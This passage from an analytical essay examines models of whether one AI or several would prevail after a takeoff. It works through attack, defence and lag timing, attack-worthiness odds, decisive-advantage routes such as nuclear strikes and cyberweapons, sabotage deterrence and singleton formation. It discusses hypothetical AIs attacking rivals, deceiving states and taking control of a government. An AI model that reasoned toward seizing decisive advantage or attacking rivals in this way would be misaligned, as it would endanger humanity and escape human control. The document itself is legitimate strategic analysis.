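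Other factors matter only through their effect on these times. For example, if the first AIs have no internet access when their takeoff ends, attack and defence will both take longer.

### From guesses about timing to a probability

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to work with the uncertainty. The simpler one requires only a guess about which of the three times will be longest. If a defence takes longer than an attack, the leader wins even with no lag. If the lag is longer than an attack, the leader strikes before the follower's takeoff has ended. Ignoring exact ties, there are six possible orders, and the leader is certain to win in the four where the attack time is not the longest.

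They imagine a forecaster who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days, with a defence taking about half as long as an attack. The forecaster might assign these probabilities:

| Order, longest time first | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | One AI wins |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | One AI wins |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | One AI wins |
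| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | One AI wins |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The four cases in which the leader is certain to win have a total probability of 0.92. This is a lower bound on the leader's chance of winning, because it also wins some of the other cases, in which the attack takes longer than either the lag or the defence. For example, if an attack takes ten days, the lag is six days and a defence takes five, the defence is ready on day eleven and the leader wins by a day. If the defence takes three days, it is ready on day nine and the follower survives by a day.

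The three orders in which the lag is longer than an attack account for 0.91 of the 0.92, so the example depends very little on whether attack is quicker than defence. A forecaster who expected a lag of a few days would need a view on that question.

The other method gives each time a probability distribution. If the three times are independent and normally distributed, then LT + DT − AT is also normally distributed, and the leader wins whenever its value is above zero. In one of the paper's examples, the mean lag is 15, the mean attack time 30 and the mean defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. LT + DT − AT then has a mean of 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. Zero is about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of a single winner is about 0.003. With a lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the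 probability is almost exactly 1.

These results are extreme because the examples assume the times are known precisely. In the first example, raising the mean lag from 15 to 30 raises the probability from 0.003 to about 0.75. If the mean lag stays at 15 but the standard deviations of the lag and the attack are 15 instead of 3, the probability is about 0.29. Nobody can estimate the duration of a superhuman cyberattack to within a few days, so the wider distributions better reflect the uncertainty.

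### Eight simplifications

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list what the simple model assumes:

1. The first AI can only attack or pursue other goals, and the second can only defend or pursue other goals.
2. Each attacks or defends as soon as possible, without weighing whether it is worthwhile.
3. Each knows which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two AIs.
5. An attack succeeds if the target has not completed a defence, and otherwise fails.
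6. There is only one round of attack and defence.
7. Each chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.
8. The AIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four assumptions in more elaborate versions of the model and discuss the others briefly. They defend the last with the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational parties may fight if they have private information and gain by misrepresenting it, or if they cannot commit to keeping a bargain. They think both conditions apply. A follower's concessions would strengthen the leader, which would still have strong reason to attack later. They accept that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep an agreement, which would make it more likely that several AIs survive.

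### When an attack is worth the risk

In the next version the leader weighs the consequences of attacking. It attacks if

p·U(win) + (1 − p)·U(fail) > U(no attack)

where U is the value it places on each outcome and p is its own estimate of the chance of success. An attack can succeed because it is faster than the defence or because the follower chose not to defend. The condition can be rearranged as

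p / (1 − p) > [U(no attack) − U(fail)] / [U(win) − U(no attack)]

The left side is the odds of success. The right side is what the leader would lose by failing divided by what it would gain by winning, both compared with leaving the follower alone. If p is 0.92, the odds are 11.5 to 1, so the leader attacks unless the loss would be more than 11.5 times the gain. If p is 0.5, a loss slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter it. If the leader would lose nothing by failing, it attacks however small its chance of winning.

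Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more to the leader than peace, because a surviving follower might obstruct it or eventually overtake and attack it. They expect a failed attack to be only somewhat worse than peace. If the loss from failure were a tenth of the gain from victory, the leader would attack whenever it thought its chance of success was above 9 percent.

An AI has less reason to attack if it would lose a lot by failing. A failed attack might end trade, which matters most when AIs specialize and need each other's products. It might also lead to a long war or sanctions from every other AI. Designers could reduce what an AI gains from winning, for instance by building it to place little value on the distant future. Hiding rivals' capabilities could also make the leader less sure of success. But the prospect of loss hardly deters a leader that is nearly certain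 to win, since with a 99% chance of success, the loss from failure would have to be 99 times the gain from victory.

In this version, the follower almost always defends, because being attacked while undefended is by far its worst outcome. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get this result by assuming that defending takes almost no resources. If defending used up much of its resources, a follower that thought an attack very unlikely might reasonably choose not to defend.

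They also let either AI attack or defend. The follower's attack succeeds against a defending leader only if LT + AT < DT, which requires a very slow defence. By attacking, the follower also risks having no defence ready if the leader strikes first, so they expect the follower to defend. They expect the leader to attack, because they rank a failed attack about as highly as a successful defence, both of which leave the two AIs as long-term adversaries.

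That ranking fits badly with their proposal to make the penalty for failure severe. If a failed attack brought ruinous retaliation, it would be much worse than a successful defence, and a cautious leader might defend. The penalty for failure therefore has more influence than they suggest when either AI can attack or defend. The most obvious source of such a penalty is the nuclear weapons that states already hold.

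### Many rivals and uncertain positions

An AI may not know whether it is ahead. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be six months ahead of its rival or six months behind. It is then less likely to attack successfully, and more likely to be the target, than an AI that knows it is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that this uncertainty favours defence.

Their conclusion holds only if a defence has a real chance of working. If the leader's attack would beat any defence the follower could prepare in time, an AI that is behind loses whether or not it defends itself, while one that is ahead would still gain by attacking. An AI could also infer its position from having survived. If leaders always attack at once and the follower's lag is longer than an attack takes, a follower never completes its takeoff, so an AI that completes one must have been first.

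With more than two AIs, the leader must overcome every rival's defence to become the only survivor. If it had a 92 percent chance against each of five rivals and the results were independent, it would defeat all five about 66 percent of the time. Against ten rivals, its chance of defeating them all would fall to 43 percent. More targets would also divide its resources and lengthen each attack.

But rivals further behind should be easier to defeat, so much depends on the closest one. The results against different rivals would also probably not be independent, because AIs with similar designs might share a weakness, and one method could then defeat them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making AIs more varied as well as more numerous. They acknowledge that having more projects makes it harder for humanity to decide against building such systems or to detect the dangerous ones.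 They also acknowledge that when designs vary more, a method that aligns one AI with human interests is less likely to work on the others.

### Whether the speed of takeoff matters

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude from the simple model that takeoff time does not affect how many AIs survive. Govind Pimpale, listed by AI Frontiers as a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a different conclusion in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. He argues that a takeoff lasting hours or weeks would put the first project far ahead of its rivals and might give it technology that was otherwise decades away. In a takeoff lasting months or years, several projects would be improving at once, so none would have a massive lead.

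Takeoff time cancels only if it is the same for both AIs. If the leader takes 12 months and the follower takes eight because it can copy the leader's methods, a follower that starts three months late finishes takeoff a month before the leader. In general, the leader can strike before the follower can defend if AT < LT + DT + (TT₂ − TT₁), where TT₁ and TT₂ are the leader's and the follower's takeoff times. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that an AI built with extra safety constraints might be slightly less capable, and that the model could give each AI its own times. A leader that added such constraints might then lose its advantage to a follower that did not.

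Even with equal takeoff times, a faster takeoff probably means faster research in general, and this can shorten the lag. As Kokotajlo's corrected model showed, a lead that stays constant in ideas shrinks in time when everyone discovers ideas faster. Suppose that an attack takes 30 days, a defence three days, and the lag is 40 days. The effect of a tenfold acceleration depends on which activities it reaches:

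| What becomes ten times faster | Attack time (days) | Lag plus defence time (days) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 43 | One AI wins |
| Research, with ideas spreading freely | 30 | 7 | Several survive |
| Attack and defence, with the lag unchanged | 3 | 40.3 | One AI wins |
| All of these | 3 | 4.3 | One AI wins |

If the attack depended on building factories or weapons, its duration would probably shrink less than the lag, as in the second row. If the attack consisted entirely of software and the leader kept its discoveries secret, the third row would be a better match. So takeoff speed can affect the outcome in either direction, even though it drops out of the equation.

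The shape of a takeoff might also matter. Bostrom imagines a project that needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If the project has a six-month lead, it becomes superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer that in their model the shape does not change the lag, the attack time or the defence time. They concede that this depends on their fifth assumption, that an attack either certainly succeeds or certainly fails. If the chance of success depends on how capable the two AIs are, the shape matters.

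Economists who study conflict use formulas for this, called contest success functions. One that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest depends on the ratio of computing power that the leader and the follower spend on the conflict, C₁ and C₂:

P(leader wins) = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

where m measures how much an advantage counts. Another depends on the difference:

P(leader wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

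If the leader commits 20 units and the follower 10, the ratio formula with m = 1 gives the leader a 67 percent chance of winning, and the difference formula with k = 0.05 gives it 62 percent. If takeoff then multiplies both amounts by ten, the ratio formula still gives 67 percent, but the difference formula gives over 99 percent. No evidence yet shows which formula would describe a fight between advanced AIs.

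### Whether attack is quicker than defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think an attack will probably take less time than a defence, and they base this mainly on computer security. Suppose the attacker and the defender each have time to find one flaw in the defender's software. The defender is safe only if both find the same flaw, which is unlikely.

The advantage may shift from the attacker to the defender as both sides invest more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws. In both, further investment by both sides favoured the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) says the cyber result arises because an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but a system that does not change has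 a finite number of flaws.

For example, suppose a system has 100 flaws. Each side finds any given flaw with probability s, independently of the other, and the defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker then has at least one usable flaw with probability 1 − (1 − s(1 − s))^100:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (s) | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
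| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

If an attacker and a defender each find 0.1 percent of flaws, AI that makes both ten times better at finding them helps the attacker. If each already finds 99 percent, AI that cuts the number they miss by 90 percent helps the defender. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests that this pattern may clarify the security effects of AI applications that essentially scale up existing capabilities.

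The example assumes that the software stays the same. But companies keep adding code, and AI lets them add it faster, so new flaws may appear about as quickly as defenders repair old ones. The example also assumes that both sides use equally good AI and that a defender can install every repair immediately. An organisation with old equipment and few staff may take months to install one.

Defenders can also use several layers of protection. If each layer stops 90 percent of attempts and the layers fail independently, three layers let through about one attempt in a thousand. An attacker who makes a thousand attempts has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and one who makes ten thousand is almost certain to succeed. A fourth layer brings the second attacker's chance back down to about 63 percent, so one more layer cancels a tenfold increase in attempts. Layers that share a weakness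 give much less protection.

Analysts in 2025 disagreed about which side AI would help more. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, says AI has traditionally helped defenders by letting them do more and respond to attacks in real time. It warns that the newest systems may help attackers disproportionately, partly because running the most capable models is becoming more expensive. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages for both sides. Attackers need only one success and choose the target and timing, while bureaucracy and the need to keep systems reliable slow defenders. But attackers have to get past every defence, they risk escalation, and attacks take time. Harvard's Belfer Center, summarising an article in the journal *International Security*, points out that the common belief in an attacker's advantage online lacks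 a clear concept or measurement.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about attack. In government tests the best American models turned known browser flaws into working attacks, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These results don't measure how quickly defenders could use the same models to find and repair the flaws first.

In the model, an attack has to permanently disable its target, which is far harder than breaking into one of the target's systems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* similarly describes cyber conflict as moving at network speed tactically but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. Estimates of attack time based on breaches are therefore probably too short. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves doubt that the model fits a conflict between AIs and humans, since disempowering humanity would probably look more like a conventional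 war.

An attacker's advantage at a given level of investment also differs from a shorter attack time, although Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the two as equivalent, because the time each side spends working is itself an investment. If Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern applies, a leader has its best chance early, and a follower that survives the early period becomes steadily harder to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest that developers find and repair flaws in their own systems before any dangerous AI exists, which would shorten the defence time after takeoff.

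### One capability at a time

The model has a single attack time, but a leader could attack with hacking, drones or disease, and each would take a different amount of time. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale examines such routes separately, asking how plausible each one is, how close the technology is, which actors could use it, what materials it needs, how long the actor would need to control a superintelligence, and what could stop it. The required period of control, which he calls breakout time, comes closest to the model's attack time. He asks, for instance, whether a rogue employee could gain a decisive advantage with only a few hours of control.

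His list has eight entries: a disarming nuclear strike, drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, industrial capture, social engineering, cyberweapons, nanotechnology, and "unknown unknowns". He expects early superintelligent systems to develop foreseeable technologies before unfamiliar ones. He expects that a leader willing to use a decisive advantage would take the first workable route, since its rivals might catch up if it waited. This supports the model's assumption that the leader attacks as soon as it can.

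Under Pimpale's definition, an actor with a decisive advantage must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance. It must also have the plausible political will to use the advantage, which Bostrom treats as a separate question. A pathogen that would kill 99 percent of people might therefore give a terrorist group a decisive advantage, but not a democracy. An enforceable treaty that put AI development under one international project could give its leading members a decisive advantage without a war.

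He distinguishes public capabilities, which work as threats, from covert ones, which lose their value if others learn of them. Secrecy effectively lengthens the follower's defence time, because the follower does not know it should start defending. It also makes harm more likely, since a secret weapon has no effect until someone uses it.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale examines the first route on his list. Only the United States and China could plausibly attempt it. The attacker would have to delay the opponent's decision to launch, find most of the weapons designed to survive a first strike, and intercept the rest, all in the same period. He estimates that preparation would take two to five years after a country gained a sufficient lead in AI.

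The inequality is hard to satisfy. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at seven months. If that lead held, an attack that took 24 months to prepare would succeed only if China needed more than 17 months to restore its defences, and one that took 60 months would succeed only if China needed more than 53. He thinks the lead might not stay constant, because AI that helps to develop better AI could widen it, and because the leader could answer each countermeasure faster than the follower could devise one. He also says that research eventually has to wait for physical experiments, however capable the AI. He concludes that the speed of deployment matters most, and that a fully reliable disarming strike may never become possible.

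His separate treatment of each route also suggests a change to the model. The leader needs only one route that works, so it wins if AT < LT + DT for any single route. Suppose the lag is five days. A hacking attack that takes ten days to carry out and two to defend against fails by three days, but a drone attack that takes 300 days to prepare and 350 to defend against succeeds. A forecaster who considered only the quickest attack would wrongly conclude that the follower was safe.

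### Whether several AIs would be safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mostly recommend measures meant to let several AIs survive. They think this is safer for people than a single winner, based on a thought experiment in which each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values.

Whether several AIs are safer than one depends on how many friendly AIs people would need. If each of ten AIs has an independent 10 percent chance of being friendly, the probability of at least one friendly AI is 65 percent, of at least two 26 percent, and of at least three 7 percent. Ten AIs are therefore safer than one if two friendly AIs are enough to protect people, but more dangerous if it takes three. In a very large population, about a tenth of the AIs would be friendly, and the result depends on whether that is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass" but do not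 say how large it would have to be.

The AIs' chances of being friendly are also probably not independent. Developers tend to use similar training methods, which may work for all of their AIs or for none. In the extreme case, if there is a 10 percent chance that every AI is friendly and a 90 percent chance that none is, having several AIs gives people no better odds than having one.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that anyone who expects lasting wars between AIs to outweigh the benefits of having several can simply reverse their recommendations.

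Another reply, in the forum essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, supposes that developers do learn to make AIs follow their operators' intentions. After a discussion with readers, its author thought that humanity could survive a world with a handful of superintelligent AIs under different governments, "but not indefinitely". If each year carried a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, for example, the chance of getting through 50 years would be about 36 percent. Over a long enough period, a single gamble on one AI's values might be safer, even if its odds were worse at the start.

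Goldstein later argued in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that two causes of war, failures of information and of commitment, are especially likely between AIs and humans, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. *The Polarity Problem* already assumes that AIs cannot reliably bargain with one another, which seems to make lasting conflict more likely. The paper's model avoids this result because a completed defence stops every later attack and leaves nothing to fight over. If defences only lowered the odds of a successful attack, each AI would have to worry about the next attempt, and the wars that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope will be rare could recur.

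## What rivals do: deterrence, sabotage and agreement

In the simplest version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a follower can only prepare a defence once it has a powerful AI of its own. States can act much earlier than that. Several already have nuclear weapons, which make them dangerous to attack however good the attacker's AI is. A state that fears losing a race can sabotage the leader's data centres, go to war before the race ends, or negotiate. These choices may keep a leader from winning, but an agreement can also produce a single dominant actor when nobody is strong enough to impose one.

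### Whether superior AI could disarm a nuclear power

A nuclear power deters attack through a secure second strike, the ability to devastate an attacker with the weapons that survive a surprise attack. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that AI will probably not take this ability away from the major powers. They think that as long as a rival keeps it, even a state far ahead in AI cannot dictate to that rival on matters the rival considers vital.

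Economic superiority alone has not let states control nuclear-armed rivals in the past. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over North Korea at a thousandfold, yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on its core interests. The hundredfold income gap in RAND's simulations would therefore not by itself give a leader control over a nuclear-armed follower.

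Winter-Levy argues that a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which will run the greater risk. This limits what nuclear weapons can protect. A follower could credibly threaten nuclear war to save its government or territory, but hardly to stop a richer country from claiming most of the Sun's energy, which is how Davidson thinks a leader might make its advantage permanent.

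To disarm a rival, a leader would have to destroy all its weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles that survived. Submarines are the hardest to find because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean that radar barely penetrates, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes. But the attacker would need to find every submarine at the same moment, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

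AI would probably help more against the missiles that Russia and China carry on trucks, because it could search satellite images quickly and shrink the area an attacker has to bombard. The defender could respond by covering roads with netting, building decoys or driving the trucks faster.

Most of these countermeasures require no advanced AI. A state can hide its trucks under netting without a powerful AI of its own, so rivals' lag in AI protects the leader much less than in the timing model. But states do not always respond promptly. The United States tracked Soviet submarines well for part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because the Soviet navy was slow to adapt.

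Missile defence looks even less promising for the leader. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, though not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Decoys are usually much cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them, and a state could get around even a perfect shield by smuggling in a weapon or sending it by sea.

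Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. The command system's weak point is the networks that connect leaders to their weapons, which may have flaws that an AI could find. Winter-Levy considers attacking these networks the most plausible route for AI and also the hardest to assess. Even a partly successful attack could delay a launch order while the attacker hunted for submarines and trucks.

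The attacker, however, would need lasting access to the networks, and a defender that discovered the intrusion might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real system. Cutting off a rival's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for that situation, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if its leadership was destroyed.

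Rodriguez concludes in the written summary of the interview that even a 95 percent effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged. The figure could mean that the strike destroys 95 percent of the warheads, so that 15 of an arsenal of 300 survive, or that it has a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, which leaves a one-in-twenty risk of retaliation.

A 95 percent chance of complete success is far harder to achieve. Suppose the 300 warheads are in separate places and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. It would destroy them all only about 5 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.98 percent chance of destroying each one, with a plan that nobody could have tested.

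Nuclear strategists disagree about how much a country would gain by destroying nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Most academic specialists think that if a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would be so terrible that destroying the other nine-tenths would hardly matter. American policy has long been based on the view that it would matter, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy called this a political question. A forecaster who relies on nuclear deterrence therefore has to estimate how much damage a government would accept as well as how many weapons an AI could find.

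Lalwani and Winter-Levy agree that a very fast takeoff would weaken their argument. Countermeasures take time, so the outcome depends on whether a leader can turn AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rivals adapt. Rivals would notice if the leader filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile shield, but they might not notice if its AI became much better at analysing intelligence the leader already had. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, add that superintelligent AI could produce elaborate deceptions that confuse a rival about what is happening.

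Winter-Levy thinks that even then, governments would be slow to adopt new technology, and a leader would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on an untested prediction. These obstacles apply mainly to human governments. An AI that had taken control of the leading state might trust its own analysis and care less about public opinion, though it would face the same physical limits. Pimpale estimates that preparing a disarming strike would take two to five years, which suggests that a takeoff of a few weeks would help mainly with the parts that need only software.

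### When a laggard might strike first

A state that is behind in AI and expects its nuclear weapons to stop protecting it soon may decide that waiting is more dangerous than fighting. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper published in December 2025, describes three possible outcomes of a race between superpowers without an international agreement: one state comes to dominate the rest, people lose control of the AI, or a state that is behind attacks and starts a war between major powers. The paper assumes that the leader's advantage keeps growing once AI does most AI research.

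The laggard attacks if it can tell it is losing, either because AI progress is predictable or because the leader fails to hide its programme. Secrecy would avoid this war but also remove the laggard's last chance to stop the leader.

The laggard's choice also depends on how well a strike would work and how costly the war would be. Let D be the loss a state would suffer if its rival came to dominate it, and W the cost of the war that a strike would start. If w is the chance of being dominated if the state waits, the expected cost of waiting is w·D. If s is the chance that a strike would prevent that domination, the expected cost of striking is W + w·(1 − s)·D. Striking is then the better choice if

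w·s > W/D

If war would be 40 percent as bad as domination and a strike would work 80 percent of the time, a lagging state would strike once it put its chance of being dominated above 50 percent. If a strike would work only 30 percent of the time, the state would not strike even if it were certain to lose the race. As the race goes on, the chance of being dominated rises, but a strike may become less likely to work if the leader moves its computers underground or spreads them out. The best moment to strike may therefore come while the lagging state is still unsure that it is losing.

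*The Manhattan Trap* considers what would keep China from attacking an American project to build superintelligence. China might not know about the project, or the United States might mislead it about the project's progress. China might hold back because it thought it could win, but it would think so only if the race were very close. The United States would then lack the lead that its planners hope to use to make its AI safe. A rival could steal the project's results instead of attacking it. Extreme secrecy would probably concentrate the work in fewer places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

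Burdette and Demelash (2025), however, examined three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a leader was more likely to attack its followers to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than followers were to attack the leader to prevent one. The condition above suggests one reason, since a leader's better AI could both raise its chance of winning and reduce its losses.

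*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is more pessimistic partly because it assumes that the best AI always improves fastest and that its discoveries do not spread. Under those assumptions, a laggard that can see its situation knows it will lose. If discoveries spread, as in Kokotajlo's corrected model, the laggard could catch up. Its decision therefore depends on whether it believes discoveries will spread, as well as on how much of the leader's progress it can see.

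Middle powers have fewer options. According to AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a summary of the same paper, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by refusing to supply it, but superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Smaller nuclear powers could threaten to use their weapons, but the threat would be vague and they would have no smaller step to take first. Most would probably ally with a superpower and hope that it won the race and respected their independence, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". Such alliances would reduce the number of independent actors before anyone had won the race.

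### A standing threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals could stop a leader without a war. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state seems about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals will disable the project. Every state expects this, so none openly attempts dominance. A rival has reason to act even if it does not expect the leader to conquer it, because the leader might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone.

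The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first gather information about a project. Insiders or hackers might then quietly corrupt its data or make its chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems would come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres. As a last resort, a state might threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues say superpowers already face this situation, and recommend making it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

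The threat of sabotage can keep several powers in the race only if rivals can see what a project is doing, reach its computers, and be believed when they threaten to act. Critics have questioned all three conditions.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can see rivals' AI progress well enough for deterrence to work, because a state can spy on most AI companies through a single flaw in a messaging program or a phone. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) replies that reliable observation is harder than this. David Abecassis, another critic, warned that AI systems doing all the research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most projections put this process at months or years.

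They also propose a threshold for sabotage, the point at which many AI systems design the next generation without human help. Anthropic's measurements suggest this point might be hard to recognise, because Claude's share of the research grew over several months without any of the work becoming fully autonomous. If a leader raised AI's share a little each month, its rivals would have no obvious moment to act.

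Hendrycks and Khoja accept that thresholds may be vague but think vague ones can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The exact threshold is unclear, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vague thresholds deter, since rivals may have other reasons to leave the grid alone.

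Frontier data centres are hard to hide and protect because they are enormous and give off a great deal of heat. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in all. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at RAND, argues that the threat to attack them is not credible because neither superpower could make a sufficiently heavy attack without nuclear weapons. The disagreement is about s, the chance that a strike would work. Cyberattacks that repeatedly ruined training runs might be enough, but a leader could recover from a single one.

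The third condition, credibility, depends on how the threat works. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists features of nuclear deterrence that sabotage lacks, including clear limits, easy attribution and certain retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their scheme needs neither retaliation nor attribution. Under their scheme, a rival would disable a dangerous project in advance, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, and the leader need not know who did it.

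However, critics at RAND pointed out that a state threatened with sabotage loses its project if it stops, and loses little more if it continues and is sabotaged. By Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's condition for attack, such a state should continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that continuing would require heavy spending on protection and would reveal the state's intentions.

Such sabotage would therefore prevent a single winner only while it kept working. If there were a 10 percent chance each year that a secret project would go unnoticed until it was too late to stop, the chance of this happening at least once in ten years would be about 65 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it will give states time to create a system of inspections.

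Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has put numbers on the argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, simplifies it to an American leader and a Chinese follower. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives another 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The same estimates also imply the probabilities of the other outcomes:

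| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not sabotage enough to cause a long delay | 28% |
| China causes a long delay, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes a long delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more. But by his definition of sabotage, the delay would occur in both of the last two rows, which total 42 percent. The 17 percent in the third row is the chance of a confrontation in which neither side has given way, so by his estimates sabotage leads to that confrontation about two times in five.

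A six-month delay could matter even if the United States did not stop. If China were seven months behind and kept its usual pace, the American lead would shrink to one month. But Delaney expects that China would have to accept limits on its own AI to get the United States to agree, and a mutual slowdown would leave the gap roughly unchanged.

The arguments from nuclear deterrence and from sabotage partly undercut each other. The more confident China is that its nuclear weapons would protect it from an American superintelligence, the less reason it has to risk war by sabotaging the project. Delaney gives nuclear deterrence as one reason to doubt that China would expect to lose its power. A forecaster who expects several powers to survive can rely on either mechanism, but should not treat the two as independently likely.

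Some proposals accept that rivals will keep developing AI, but try to make the consequences less dangerous. In April 2026, RAND researchers proposed a strategy called AGI Rideout. The strategy is to make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against fast-changing military uses of AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In the timing model, such preparation shortens the time a state needs to defend itself, so several actors are more likely to survive. But making a leader's data centres harder to disrupt also makes it harder for rivals to stop that leader by sabotage.

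### One order by treaty or merger

Bostrom's singleton needs only one decision-making agency at the highest level, so states could create one by agreement. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes several ways this could begin. The nuclear powers might put all frontier AI development in one jointly inspected group of data centres and build a superintelligence that serves all their governments. They might discover one country's secret project and force it to join a shared one. Or a long standoff might end in a treaty enforced by AI systems whose compliance every party can verify.

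The essay counts all of these as multipolar because no country dominates the rest. Under Bostrom's definition, though, a single superintelligence that shapes the rest of history on behalf of several governments would be a singleton. The essay forecasts about a 17 percent chance of a unipolar outcome, 25 percent of a multipolar one and 58 percent of existential catastrophe. It does not divide the 25 percent among its stories, so counting every joint arrangement as one actor could raise the probability of a single dominant actor from 17 percent to as much as 42 percent, without any change in what the forecaster expects to happen.

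Another route starts inside organisations. Wei Dai, who writes on AI at LessWrong, argued in 2019 that AIs with shared values would remove the coordination costs that limit how large organisations can grow. A company that hires more people must supervise them, settle their disputes and stop them from pursuing their own interests at its expense. Eventually this costs more than another employee adds.

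For example, suppose each employee produces 10 units and each pair of employees loses 0.01 units to disputes and supervision. The company's net output is highest at about 1,000 employees. If copies of one AI replaced them and the loss per pair fell to 0.001 units, the best size would be about 10,000. With no loss, the organisation could keep growing until it ran out of resources or customers.

If Dai is right, a small number of AI-run organisations could absorb much of an economy without any of them having a secret technology. Even if rivals copied the leader's discoveries, the largest organisation could still be the most efficient. But shared values would remove only some of the disadvantages of being large. AIs with the same goals would still have to exchange information and divide up the work, and Hanson's point that useful knowledge is spread across many places would still apply. Governments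 could also break up a company that grew too large, though they would be less willing to break up a national organisation that they thought they needed against a foreign one.

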